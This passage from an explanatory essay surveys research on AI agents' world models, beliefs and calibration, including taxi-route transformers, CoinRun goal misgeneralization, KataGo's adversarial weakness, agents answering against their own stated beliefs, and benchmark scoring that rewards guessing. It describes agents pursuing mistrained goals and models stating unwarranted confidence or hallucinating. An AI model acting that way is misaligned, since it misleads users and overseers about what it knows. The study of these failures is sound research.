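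When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent in ordinary tests, so their explanation seems to account for most of those illegal turns. With frequent detours, the success rate rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, which means the change prevented about a quarter of the failures.

For the networks trained on shortest routes, the original conclusion looks stronger. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections from the networks' activations, and recover the results of only 12 to 24 per cent of moves. The networks encoded the direction of the destination, and changing that encoding changed their route. Encoding this direction and remembering common routes is apparently enough to give good directions when nobody interferes with the route.

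Later training methods have improved networks' internal maps more than their ability to navigate. In smaller networks trained on random walks, also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised the share of recoverable moves from 82 to 95 per cent, but raised the success rate with detours only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Newton's laws explain the orbits that Kepler's laws only describe, using a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. It predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a "nonsensical law of gravitation" that changed depending on which part of the data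 they used. They concluded that the network had instead learned separate rules of thumb.

A network can predict a planet's path without calculating the force if it can work out the shape of the orbit from earlier positions. But accurate predictions carry information about the force. Suppose a model predicts that a dropped stone will be 100, 95.1 and 80.4 metres above the ground at one-second intervals. The stone falls 4.9 metres in the first second and 14.7 in the next, so its acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared. Someone could apply the same calculation to the transformer's predictions for planets.

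The further training instead tests whether the network generalises from a few examples of forces in line with Newton's theory, and it evidently doesn't. In terms of the four claims, the network's outputs carry information about gravity, but the network doesn't appear to use a general law of gravity to produce them.

### Telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal

A system can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

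The usual interpretation is that the agent learned the goal of reaching the end. But it could instead want the coin and have learned that coins are always at the end. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in training and the same run past the coin in the test, so other tests are needed to separate them:

| Test | If the agent seeks the coin but expects it at the end | If the agent seeks the end of the level |
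|---|---|---|
| It reaches the end and finds no coin | It searches or turns back | It stays there |
| It sees many coins in other places, without any reward | It starts going to them | It keeps running to the end |
| Someone changes the coin's position in its activations | Its route changes | Its route stays the same |

The false-belief explanation is less likely because the coin is often in plain sight when the agent runs past. The agent would have to keep its belief despite clear evidence against it. However, the network may not recognise a coin that isn't next to the end wall. It may also have no goal or belief in any useful sense, only a habit of moving right and jumping over things. Its behaviour at an empty end wall, where it has never had to do anything, might then be meaningless, and we would learn little from the table's first test.

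Training without rewards isn't a clean test either, because new observations can change what an agent pursues as well as what it expects, at least with a suitable learning algorithm. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels with the coin in new places, without information about rewards there, and learned to go to the coin. Its learning algorithm was designed to handle such ambiguities.

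The same ambiguity affects the Atari results. *HackAtari* (2024) classifies the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle as goal misgeneralization. A mistaken cue seems a better description, because the agents use the paddle to find the ball, and returning the ball still earns them points. In Kangaroo, by contrast, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo, but Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize fighting enemies. If such an agent does badly once the enemies are gone, it may still understand the game but have nothing left that it was trained to pursue.

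The distinction matters because one kind of failure can be much harder to fix than the other. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent go to coins anywhere. The agent only had to separate two things that had always appeared together. Go, by contrast, has a huge variety of rings of stones, and years of added examples haven't covered them all.

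### Whether the cases contradict the theorems

Researchers found most of these errors by making a system fail, but the theorems about competent agents apply only to systems that do well on every relevant task, or at least on average. A failure can't contradict a theorem that assumes such failures don't occur. KataGo, for example, wins about 3 per cent of its games against an adversary that human amateurs can beat. If a sensible player would win nearly all of those games, KataGo's regret against this adversary is about 97 per cent.

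KataGo falls outside the theorem of Richens and colleagues for two other reasons. Its only goal is to win, and some Go positions can't be reached from others. Nayebi's requirement of low *average* regret doesn't rule out the error either, because large rings are rare in ordinary games.

The Pong agents are what one would expect from Richens and Everitt's work on changing environments. The ball's movement causes the opponent's movement, and the agent infers the first from the second. Once someone controls the opponent directly, that inference fails. An agent that played well after any such change would have to distinguish cause from effect. Strictly speaking, though, their theorem doesn't cover Pong, because the agent's own moves affect where the ball goes next.

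The taxi networks come closest to a contradiction because they can aim for thousands of different destinations. Suppose an agent always took the shortest route between any two intersections. An observer could give it every pair of intersections and note which routes consisted of a single move. Each of these would reveal a street, and together they would give a nearly complete map. A policy that performed this task perfectly would therefore have to contain that map, even without the long goals that Richens and colleagues use.

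But researchers measured the 97 per cent success rate only on uninterrupted rides that resembled the training data. After a detour, the taxi is at an ordinary intersection that it reached by an unfamiliar series of turns. The network would probably find a good route if someone entered that intersection as a new origin, but it can't work out its position from those turns. The networks trained on shortest routes therefore fail when they need information that their activations don't encode, which agrees with the theorems about memory.

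An agent would seem to contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues if its regret never exceeded 10 per cent on any goal with up to 51 sub-goals, but its choices implied a probability of 0.3 where the true one was 0.5. That error is larger than the theorem's bound allows, so either the measurements missed some goals, the environment broke one of the assumptions, or the proof contained an error. An agent would seem to contradict Nayebi's theorem if it reliably made different bets after two histories even though its memory and current observation were the same in both cases.

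A probe that found no map would not be a contradiction, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns only the agent's choices.

The cases do count against a looser claim that people often draw from the theorems, that a highly skilled system must have an accurate model of its domain. KataGo is the strongest counterexample. It trained by playing against a copy of itself, an equally strong opponent that should have exposed its weaknesses, and it surpassed every human player. It still misjudged a kind of position that amateurs can learn to handle, because such positions seldom arose in those games.

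## How language-model agents update on evidence and act on it

Language-model agents usually write out some reasoning before each action, so researchers can check whether an observation changes the written reasoning and whether the next action matches it. Often the observation doesn't change the reasoning, or the action doesn't match it.

### Whether language models have beliefs

Some critics hold that language models can't have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses the task a system was trained on with how it does that task. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a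 model might track which statements are true because this helps it predict the next word.

How much knowing facts about the world helps a language model predict text depends on the text. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is useful for continuing a geography textbook, but knowing what flat-earthers write is more useful for continuing a post by one of them. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that some situations put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, and conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

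To help answer it, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something in a model's activations as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions the model should be able to answer, most of what researchers decode is true.
- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs are consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't.
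- **Uniformity.** The same decoding method works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

No single criterion is enough. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe for truth that classified 81–83 per cent of simple scientific statements correctly. On negated versions of such statements, its accuracy fell to 37–41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding some negated sentences to its training raised this only to 53–60 per cent, so the probe had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

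They also tested a method that trains a probe for coherence rather than truth. The probe is trained to give each statement and its negation two clearly different probabilities that add up to 1. In the model's last layer, it achieved this by detecting negation. It gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with "not" 0.035, and was right only 55 per cent of the time. More recent probes, trained on more varied statements, do better on large models but are still only moderately coherent.

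These criteria apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how the model's beliefs should change as it reads new information, partly because researchers didn't yet have good ways to measure such changes.

### Stated, probed and inferred beliefs

Suppose an agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Researchers can find out what the agent believes in three ways. They can ask it to list the cups that are still possible, which gives its *stated* belief. They can train a probe to read the possibilities from its activations, which gives a *probed* belief. Or they can work out an *inferred* belief from its actions. The agent acts as if it were unsure if it lifts another cup, and as if it were sure if it submits cup 4 as its final answer.

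The three measurements can give different results. The agent may write that two cups are possible and then submit one of them. A probe can also be more accurate than the system it reads. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle believes the opposite. Inferring beliefs from choices is difficult because choices also depend on goals. An agent that submits cup 4 may be sure of its answer or may just strongly prefer to avoid delay.

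In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that behaviour offered little evidence about a language model's beliefs, because models did no long-term planning and had no use for the money that researchers pay people to bet honestly. Language models now carry out multi-step tasks with a clear test of success, so their choices are better evidence of their beliefs than they were then.

### Tests against Bayes' rule

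Bayes' rule implies that an agent can't expect its belief to rise or fall on average. In the tiger problem, an agent whose belief is 0.85 after one growl will hear a second from the same side with probability 0.745, which would raise its belief to 0.97. Otherwise its belief will return to 0.5. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.85.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related condition by letting models extend sequences of data with their own predictions. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty didn't change with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Their models started with biased estimates of how often a coin lands heads, which caused most of the error, but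 adjusted to the flips they were given roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Both studies measured a kind of stated belief, the probabilities that models gave to possible continuations of a text, and no action depended on those probabilities.

In the main task of *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), an assistant recommends one of three flights, finds out which one the user wanted, and tries again with new flights for several rounds. A program that applies Bayes' rule kept improving as it inferred preferences such as how much the user cares about price, but language models improved little after the first round.

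Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the flight the user wanted, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. A likely reason is that one round doesn't provide enough evidence to know what the user wants. A model trained on the right answer therefore has to recommend a flight the evidence doesn't support, while the program's recommendation is always a reasonable response to the evidence so far.

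### Observations that change nothing

Sometimes an agent ignores an observation completely. In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases from trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They added a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key was in a box, to the agent's history and took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. To remove any general bias towards one answer, they subtracted the difference they got when they asked the question without the history.

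Wang and colleagues measured the agents' beliefs at three points. Before the action, the agents leaned only slightly either way. After the action but before its result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved them a little in the right direction, but on average they were still wrong. The researchers call this *belief inertia*. They describe their method as probing, but it uses the model's answer to a question, so it measures a stated belief rather than one decoded from activations.

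When the researchers added a description of the true situation to the history, the agents' answers became correct and they completed more of the tasks, so they could evidently use the information once it was stated explicitly. But the description repeats, in plainer words, something the agent has already seen, so the test can't distinguish an agent that keeps its expectation despite the evidence from one that overlooks the relevant part of a long text. The researchers also chose the 100 cases because the problem occurred in them, so they don't show how common it is.

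As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had agents write down what they expected to happen, compare it with what they observed, and then revise a written summary of the situation. The success rate of a small model trained by reinforcement learning rose from 70.8 to 79.1 per cent on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. For the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, which received instructions but no training, it rose from 47.6 to 49.8 per cent. Both models already had the observation in their input when they wrote their expectations, so the expectations may not have been real predictions.

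### Answering before the evidence is in

An agent can also read the evidence correctly and then act as if it hadn't. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this with the four cups and other tasks. Before every action, the agent writes down the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4". It then either gathers more evidence or submits a final answer. The simulator uses the rules of each task to calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer had a probability of at least 0.95.

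They tested three small open models that process images and text on three sets of tasks. HiddenGames includes the cups, Minesweeper and other puzzles. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large scene through a small window and has up to 35 moves before it must choose among eight or ten candidates. RoboQuest consists of robot tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out. Exact probabilities aren't available in RoboQuest, so they counted the evidence as sufficient once the agent had met every requirement of the task.

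The agents were instructed to commit to an answer only once the evidence identified it. Sin and colleagues examined the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's stated belief still listed several answers. Before any further training, the models committed on 3 to 68 per cent of these turns, depending on the model and the set of tasks. When an agent did so, its stated belief correctly left the answer open, but an observer would infer from its action that it was sure.

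Training with an outcome reward made the agents slightly less accurate, with two standard methods lowering accuracy by an average of 1.0 and 5.1 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and task set. In principle, the outcome reward favours gathering more evidence before answering. With two cups left, an agent that submits one immediately is right half the time, while an agent that lifts one more cup can always be right, though its reward is slightly discounted for the delay. But training uses the rewards from individual attempts, and a lucky guess is rewarded as much as an answer backed by evidence. One of the methods compares several attempts at the same task, so it gets no training signal when all of them fail. After 50 updates, all attempts still failed in 19 to 53 per cent of its comparisons.

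### Rewarding what the evidence supports

Sin and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with one based on the exact probabilities. A program with access to these probabilities looks ahead and calculates how likely it would be to take each possible action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of that likelihood for the action it chose. With cups 2 and 4 left, lifting either cup gives a reward of almost zero. Submitting cup 4 gives −7.42, because the program would do so about one time in 1,700. The agent receives this penalty whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4.

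The method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs*, or RLVB. The reward does not depend on the line the agent writes, though training changes both the line and the action. After training, the agents committed on only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their line still listed several answers. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 17.1 points on average.

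Sin and colleagues also tried a language-model judge that was given the right answer and rewarded true statements of belief. Combined with an outcome reward, the judge's reward raised accuracy by only 7.9 points on average. When cups 2 and 4 are both still possible, such a judge gives a higher reward to an agent that names only the correct cup, even though the agent has seen nothing that rules out the other.

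The following table shows where RLVB's improvement came from. The last row compares the trained agents with original models that also wrote the line, and gives the range across the three models:

| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, original models | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, after RLVB | 51% | 12% | 74% |
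| Change in accuracy from answering with more evidence (points) | +26.7 | +15.8 | +31.8 |
| Change in accuracy at the same level of evidence (points) | −8.5 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| Change in how often the written line is exactly right (points) | −5.8 to +12.5 | −7.8 to −4.9 | +0.4 to +12.2 |

The agents improved because they took more steps before answering. They gathered about as much evidence per step as the original models, and their answers were no better when they had the same amount of evidence.

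The trained agents' stated beliefs were not consistently more exact than the original models', but this comparison is a little unfair to the trained agents because they spent many turns in late stages of the tasks that the original models rarely reached. In HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, Sin and colleagues also compared stated beliefs at stages that both kinds of agent reached while several answers were still possible. At those stages, the trained agents' stated beliefs were exactly right more often for every model and group of tasks, and they settled on a single answer too early less often.

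At the later stages, agents misread the evidence more often. The share of episodes that ended in a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4 per cent to 10–15 per cent. An agent that guesses before it has sufficient evidence cannot make this error.

### Whether the stated belief guides the action

An obvious alternative is to reward accurate statements directly. Sin and colleagues tried this with one of the models, using a smaller set of training examples:

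| Accuracy | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Reward for the written line only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Reward for the action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both rewards | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding the line alone did not teach the agent when to stop looking. With both rewards, its lines were exactly right more often, but it committed almost every time it had narrowed the possibilities to one, whether or not the evidence had ruled out the others. In HiddenGames, it committed on 98 per cent of these turns when the evidence left one answer and on 95 per cent when the evidence still allowed several.

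RLVB's agents seem to follow what they have written more than the evidence, even without a reward for the line they write. On the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, they committed to an answer on about 79 per cent of the turns where their line listed only one, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. When they did, they almost always submitted the listed answer.

This agreement doesn't prove that the line causes the action, because both could come from an earlier stage of the same computation. A direct test would be to delete "cup 2" from the agent's line, leave everything it has seen unchanged, and check whether it then submits cup 4.

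In Minesweeper, the agents also learned to persist too long, often taking steps that revealed nothing new when they should have given their best guess. An agent that fully understood its evidence would recognise when further steps would reveal nothing more. After training, the agents ended 19 per cent of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7 per cent for the original models. Nearly all of the trained agents' unanswered episodes were in Minesweeper.

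A simpler remedy is to ask the agent, when it first submits an answer, to check whether the evidence singles out that answer. This raised the original models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed it by less than 2 points on the other two sets. On the tabletop tasks, the agents mostly repeated their answer. In many of those cases, the line stating their belief had already listed a single answer before the evidence justified it, so a reminder to consult that belief couldn't help.

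### Correct reasoning and greedy choices

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had already found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that a language model often fails to act on its own correct reasoning. The model had to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts, after first scoring each machine by a standard rule that gives a bonus to machines tried less often. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. When it reasoned correctly, it still chose the machine that had paid best so far 58 per cent of the time, and the machine the rule favoured only 21 per cent.

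The slot-machine model had in effect worked out the right action and then took a different one. An agent that lists cups 2 and 4 has worked out only what is possible, and still has to infer that it should lift another cup. The slot-machine result is therefore the clearer case of a system acting against its own conclusion, since some early answers in the cups task could come from poor planning. In both cases the agent stops gathering evidence too soon.

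Schmied and colleagues found that training on rewards narrowed the gap and made the model explore more. This seems to conflict with the failure of outcome rewards in the cups task. The results may differ because a slot machine gives a reward after every pull, so training can credit individual choices, whereas the cups task gives feedback only at the end, on whether the answer was right.

### Keeping a record during long tasks

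In a long task, an agent also has to remember what it has learned and notice when that information is out of date. Many agents keep written notes to do this. Liao and colleagues, whose agent gave up on a software service after a few timeouts, propose that the notes hold several possible explanations with a number for each. An observation that supports an explanation raises that explanation's number from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence. For example, if $p$ is 0.6 and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the new number is 0.8. Evidence for a rival explanation lowers it to 0.25.

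The method doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and the numbers for rival explanations needn't add up to 1. But the agent can see that the service may only have been busy, which gives it a reason to try again. Of the methods compared, it had the best average results on ALFWorld and on a test of memory for long conversations.

Better notes don't help if the world changes while the agent isn't looking. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gave agents a record of facts that could change, such as whether a tool was available or a door was locked. The agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. An agent could check any entry, but each check took a step that it could have used for the task, so Good's proof about free evidence doesn't apply.

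The EnvProbe method decides which entries to check by scoring each one on its importance to the task, whether the next action depends on it, the time since it was last checked, and how unsure the agent reports being. In tasks with tools, 43 per cent of the entries were correct at the end, compared with 31 per cent for agents that checked at fixed intervals. In spatial tasks, such as finding a route through changing connections, the figures were 34 and 30 per cent.

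When Song and Cai left the agent's reported uncertainty out of the score, the tool-task record became more accurate, with 49 per cent of entries correct. An agent can be confidently wrong, and a method that relies on its reports will miss those errors. But the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5 to 8.2 per cent, which Song and Cai attribute to a trade-off, since steps spent repairing the record can't be spent on the task. This trade-off didn't appear in the spatial tasks, where a score based only on importance and dependence gave both the most accurate record and the highest success rate of the practical methods.

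Checking can also leave an agent's record less accurate than not checking. In one comparison on spatial tasks, agents that never checked ended with 39 per cent of their entries correct, while agents that checked the entries they reported being least sure of ended with 35 per cent. Song and Cai compare a written record with the truth, so they measure stated beliefs. Their results show that the accuracy of the whole record predicts success poorly when only a few entries matter for the next action.

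The records in EnvProbe describe the current state of the environment. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of how the environment works. When a prediction fails, the agent forms a hypothesis, for example that a certain compound breaks down above 80 degrees. The hypothesis may guide later plans only after independent tests in different episodes and with different objects have supported it. Counterexamples narrow or remove the rule.

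On ALFWorld, this system completed 66.4 per cent of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.1 per cent with GPT-5.4. When the researchers stopped learned rules from guiding predictions and plans, it completed 42.5 and 44.8 per cent. The language models' weights stayed the same, and fixed procedures outside the models determined when a rule had enough support. So the combined system revises its beliefs in response to evidence and acts on them, but the experiment doesn't show that the language model would do either without the procedures around it.

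### Predicting before acting

Developers can also train the model to predict its environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as a reason to do so. The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model, but it doesn't follow that giving an agent a better one makes it more capable.

The Qwen Team tested this second claim. They trained a language model to read earlier actions and results, along with a new action, and predict what the environment would return. If the action was a terminal command, for example, the model had to predict what the computer would print. This training involved no tool use or multi-step tasks. The team then tested the model as an agent without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. It also improved on six other benchmarks,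 three of which covered kinds of task absent from the prediction training.

To find out why, the researchers searched the model's reasoning during the command-line tasks for explicit predictions and compared them with what happened. The predictions were correct 69.9 per cent of the time before the training and 78.3 per cent after. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. The trained model predicted that changing the routing settings wouldn't help, because the server checks the recipient before the routing, so it changed the list of recipients instead. The untrained model got the order backwards and ran out of time.

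These are stated beliefs about the immediate future, and the percentages cover only the turns on which the model wrote one down. The two versions of the model may have made predictions on different turns, so part of the difference could come from how hard those turns were to predict. In the mail-server example, the trained model's next action followed from its prediction, which suggests that it used the prediction. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* points out that predicting an environment also exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the handling of long texts. Any of these could make a model a better agent, so more accurate predictions may account for only some of the improvement.

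## How rewards affect calibration

The agents in the cups task answered too early partly because an outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer backed by evidence. Other rewards encourage a system to estimate accurately how likely its answer is to be correct, or to report that estimate honestly. Small differences in the scoring can determine which of these a reward encourages.

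### When guessing pays

Suppose a system can answer a question or reply "I don't know", and its best answer is right with probability $p$. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering is worth $p$ on average and declining is worth nothing. Guessing never loses, so the system gains nothing from knowing $p$. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, answering is worth

$$p - c(1-p)$$

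which is positive only if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. Answering therefore pays only above 50 per cent confidence if a mistake costs 1 point, above 75 per cent if it costs 3, and above 90 per cent if it costs 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare two models that know the same things, one of which admits when it is unsure while the other always guesses. Suppose both are sure of 60 answers out of 100, and their best guesses on the other 40 questions are right a quarter of the time:

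| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score if mistakes cost nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Score if mistakes cost 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Score if mistakes cost 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Most benchmarks use the scoring in the third row. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited ones that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Developers choose between training methods partly by their benchmark results, so Kalai and colleagues expect the same habits to develop even though benchmarks aren't training rewards. They want the main benchmarks to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the instructions.

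With a fixed penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a system benefits only from knowing whether its confidence is above 75 per cent. As with graded bets, it needs something close to the probability itself only if the penalty varies. Not every task should have a large penalty. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, pointed out when it launched a test of factual knowledge that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in programming, whereas an invented fact is never useful.

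### Rewarding an honest report

A trainer can also ask for a confidence level along with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence $q$. The expected reward is

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right] \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

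The last term is zero if the model reports its true probability of being right and negative if it reports anything else. An honest model earns $p^2$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If $p$ is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.49, a report of 0.9 earns 0.45 and a report of 1 earns 0.40. A report of 0.8 earns 0.48, so the reward does little to correct small errors.

The logarithmic score also makes the honest report best for any given answer, but adding it to a reward for correctness can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than the model's best one. A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer and says so would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 points on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.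 The squared error avoids this because it is never large enough to cancel the gain from a better answer.

Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the model should always answer, however unsure it is, because its expected reward, $p^2$, is never negative. The reader then decides how much confidence is enough.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text using the logarithmic score, which favours honest probabilities. They then turn it into an assistant in *post-training*, often with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. The model's *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. This is the best-known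 evidence that post-training harms calibration, but it covers one old model and doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible.

A well-calibrated text predictor still produces falsehoods. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 days the same probability. Nobody could fault these probabilities, but if the model writes down a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this by asking how well the model's probabilities separate valid statements from plausible errors. If $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, then

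$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\,(\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The misclassification rate is measured on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. $\delta$ is a form of miscalibration. For unseen birthdays, the uniform model's probabilities can't separate truth from error, so the misclassification rate is one half. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is almost exactly the model's error rate. For similar reasons, if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

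The remedy is to say "I don't know" when no answer is likely enough, and post-training could teach this if its rewards favoured it. Damani and colleagues tested what happens with and without such a reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HotpotQA that require combining two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model's confidence ought to depend on the evidence in front of it. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions:

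| | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for correctness only | Reward with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average squared error of confidence, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
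| Expected calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The figures in the middle column are what a model would get by claiming to be certain of every answer. Both error figures for HotpotQA equal the model's 37 per cent rate of wrong answers, and its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the original model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was already about 93 per cent. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell after training because it was right more often, even though its confidence also rose. On the other questions, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

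Damani and colleagues didn't ask the model trained with the correctness reward for its confidence until after training, so the reward didn't directly encourage it to express certainty. Rewarding guesses explains why a model answers when it should decline, but doesn't by itself explain why it then expresses certainty.

The confidence term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But a model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always reported that figure would have no calibration error, and its average squared error would be 0.24, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. Most of the trained model's improvement could therefore have come from learning how often it is right overall, and a smaller part from learning *which* answers are right. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The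 RLVB study applied a similar idea to an agent's actions instead of its stated confidence.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with thousands of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the company replaced it with a harder version of 3,000 questions in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as

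$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model's hallucination rate is how often it gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent at its maximum effort setting in November 2026, although only one model answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

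Capability alone evidently doesn't determine how often a model guesses. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, 8 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent at high effort and 4 per cent at medium effort. Models of similar overall ability can also differ greatly. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on Artificial Analysis' overall index of several benchmarks, but Astra's hallucination rate is 50 per cent.

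The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These give approximate totals for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, and for Gemini 4 Argon:

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
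|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 9 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 4% |

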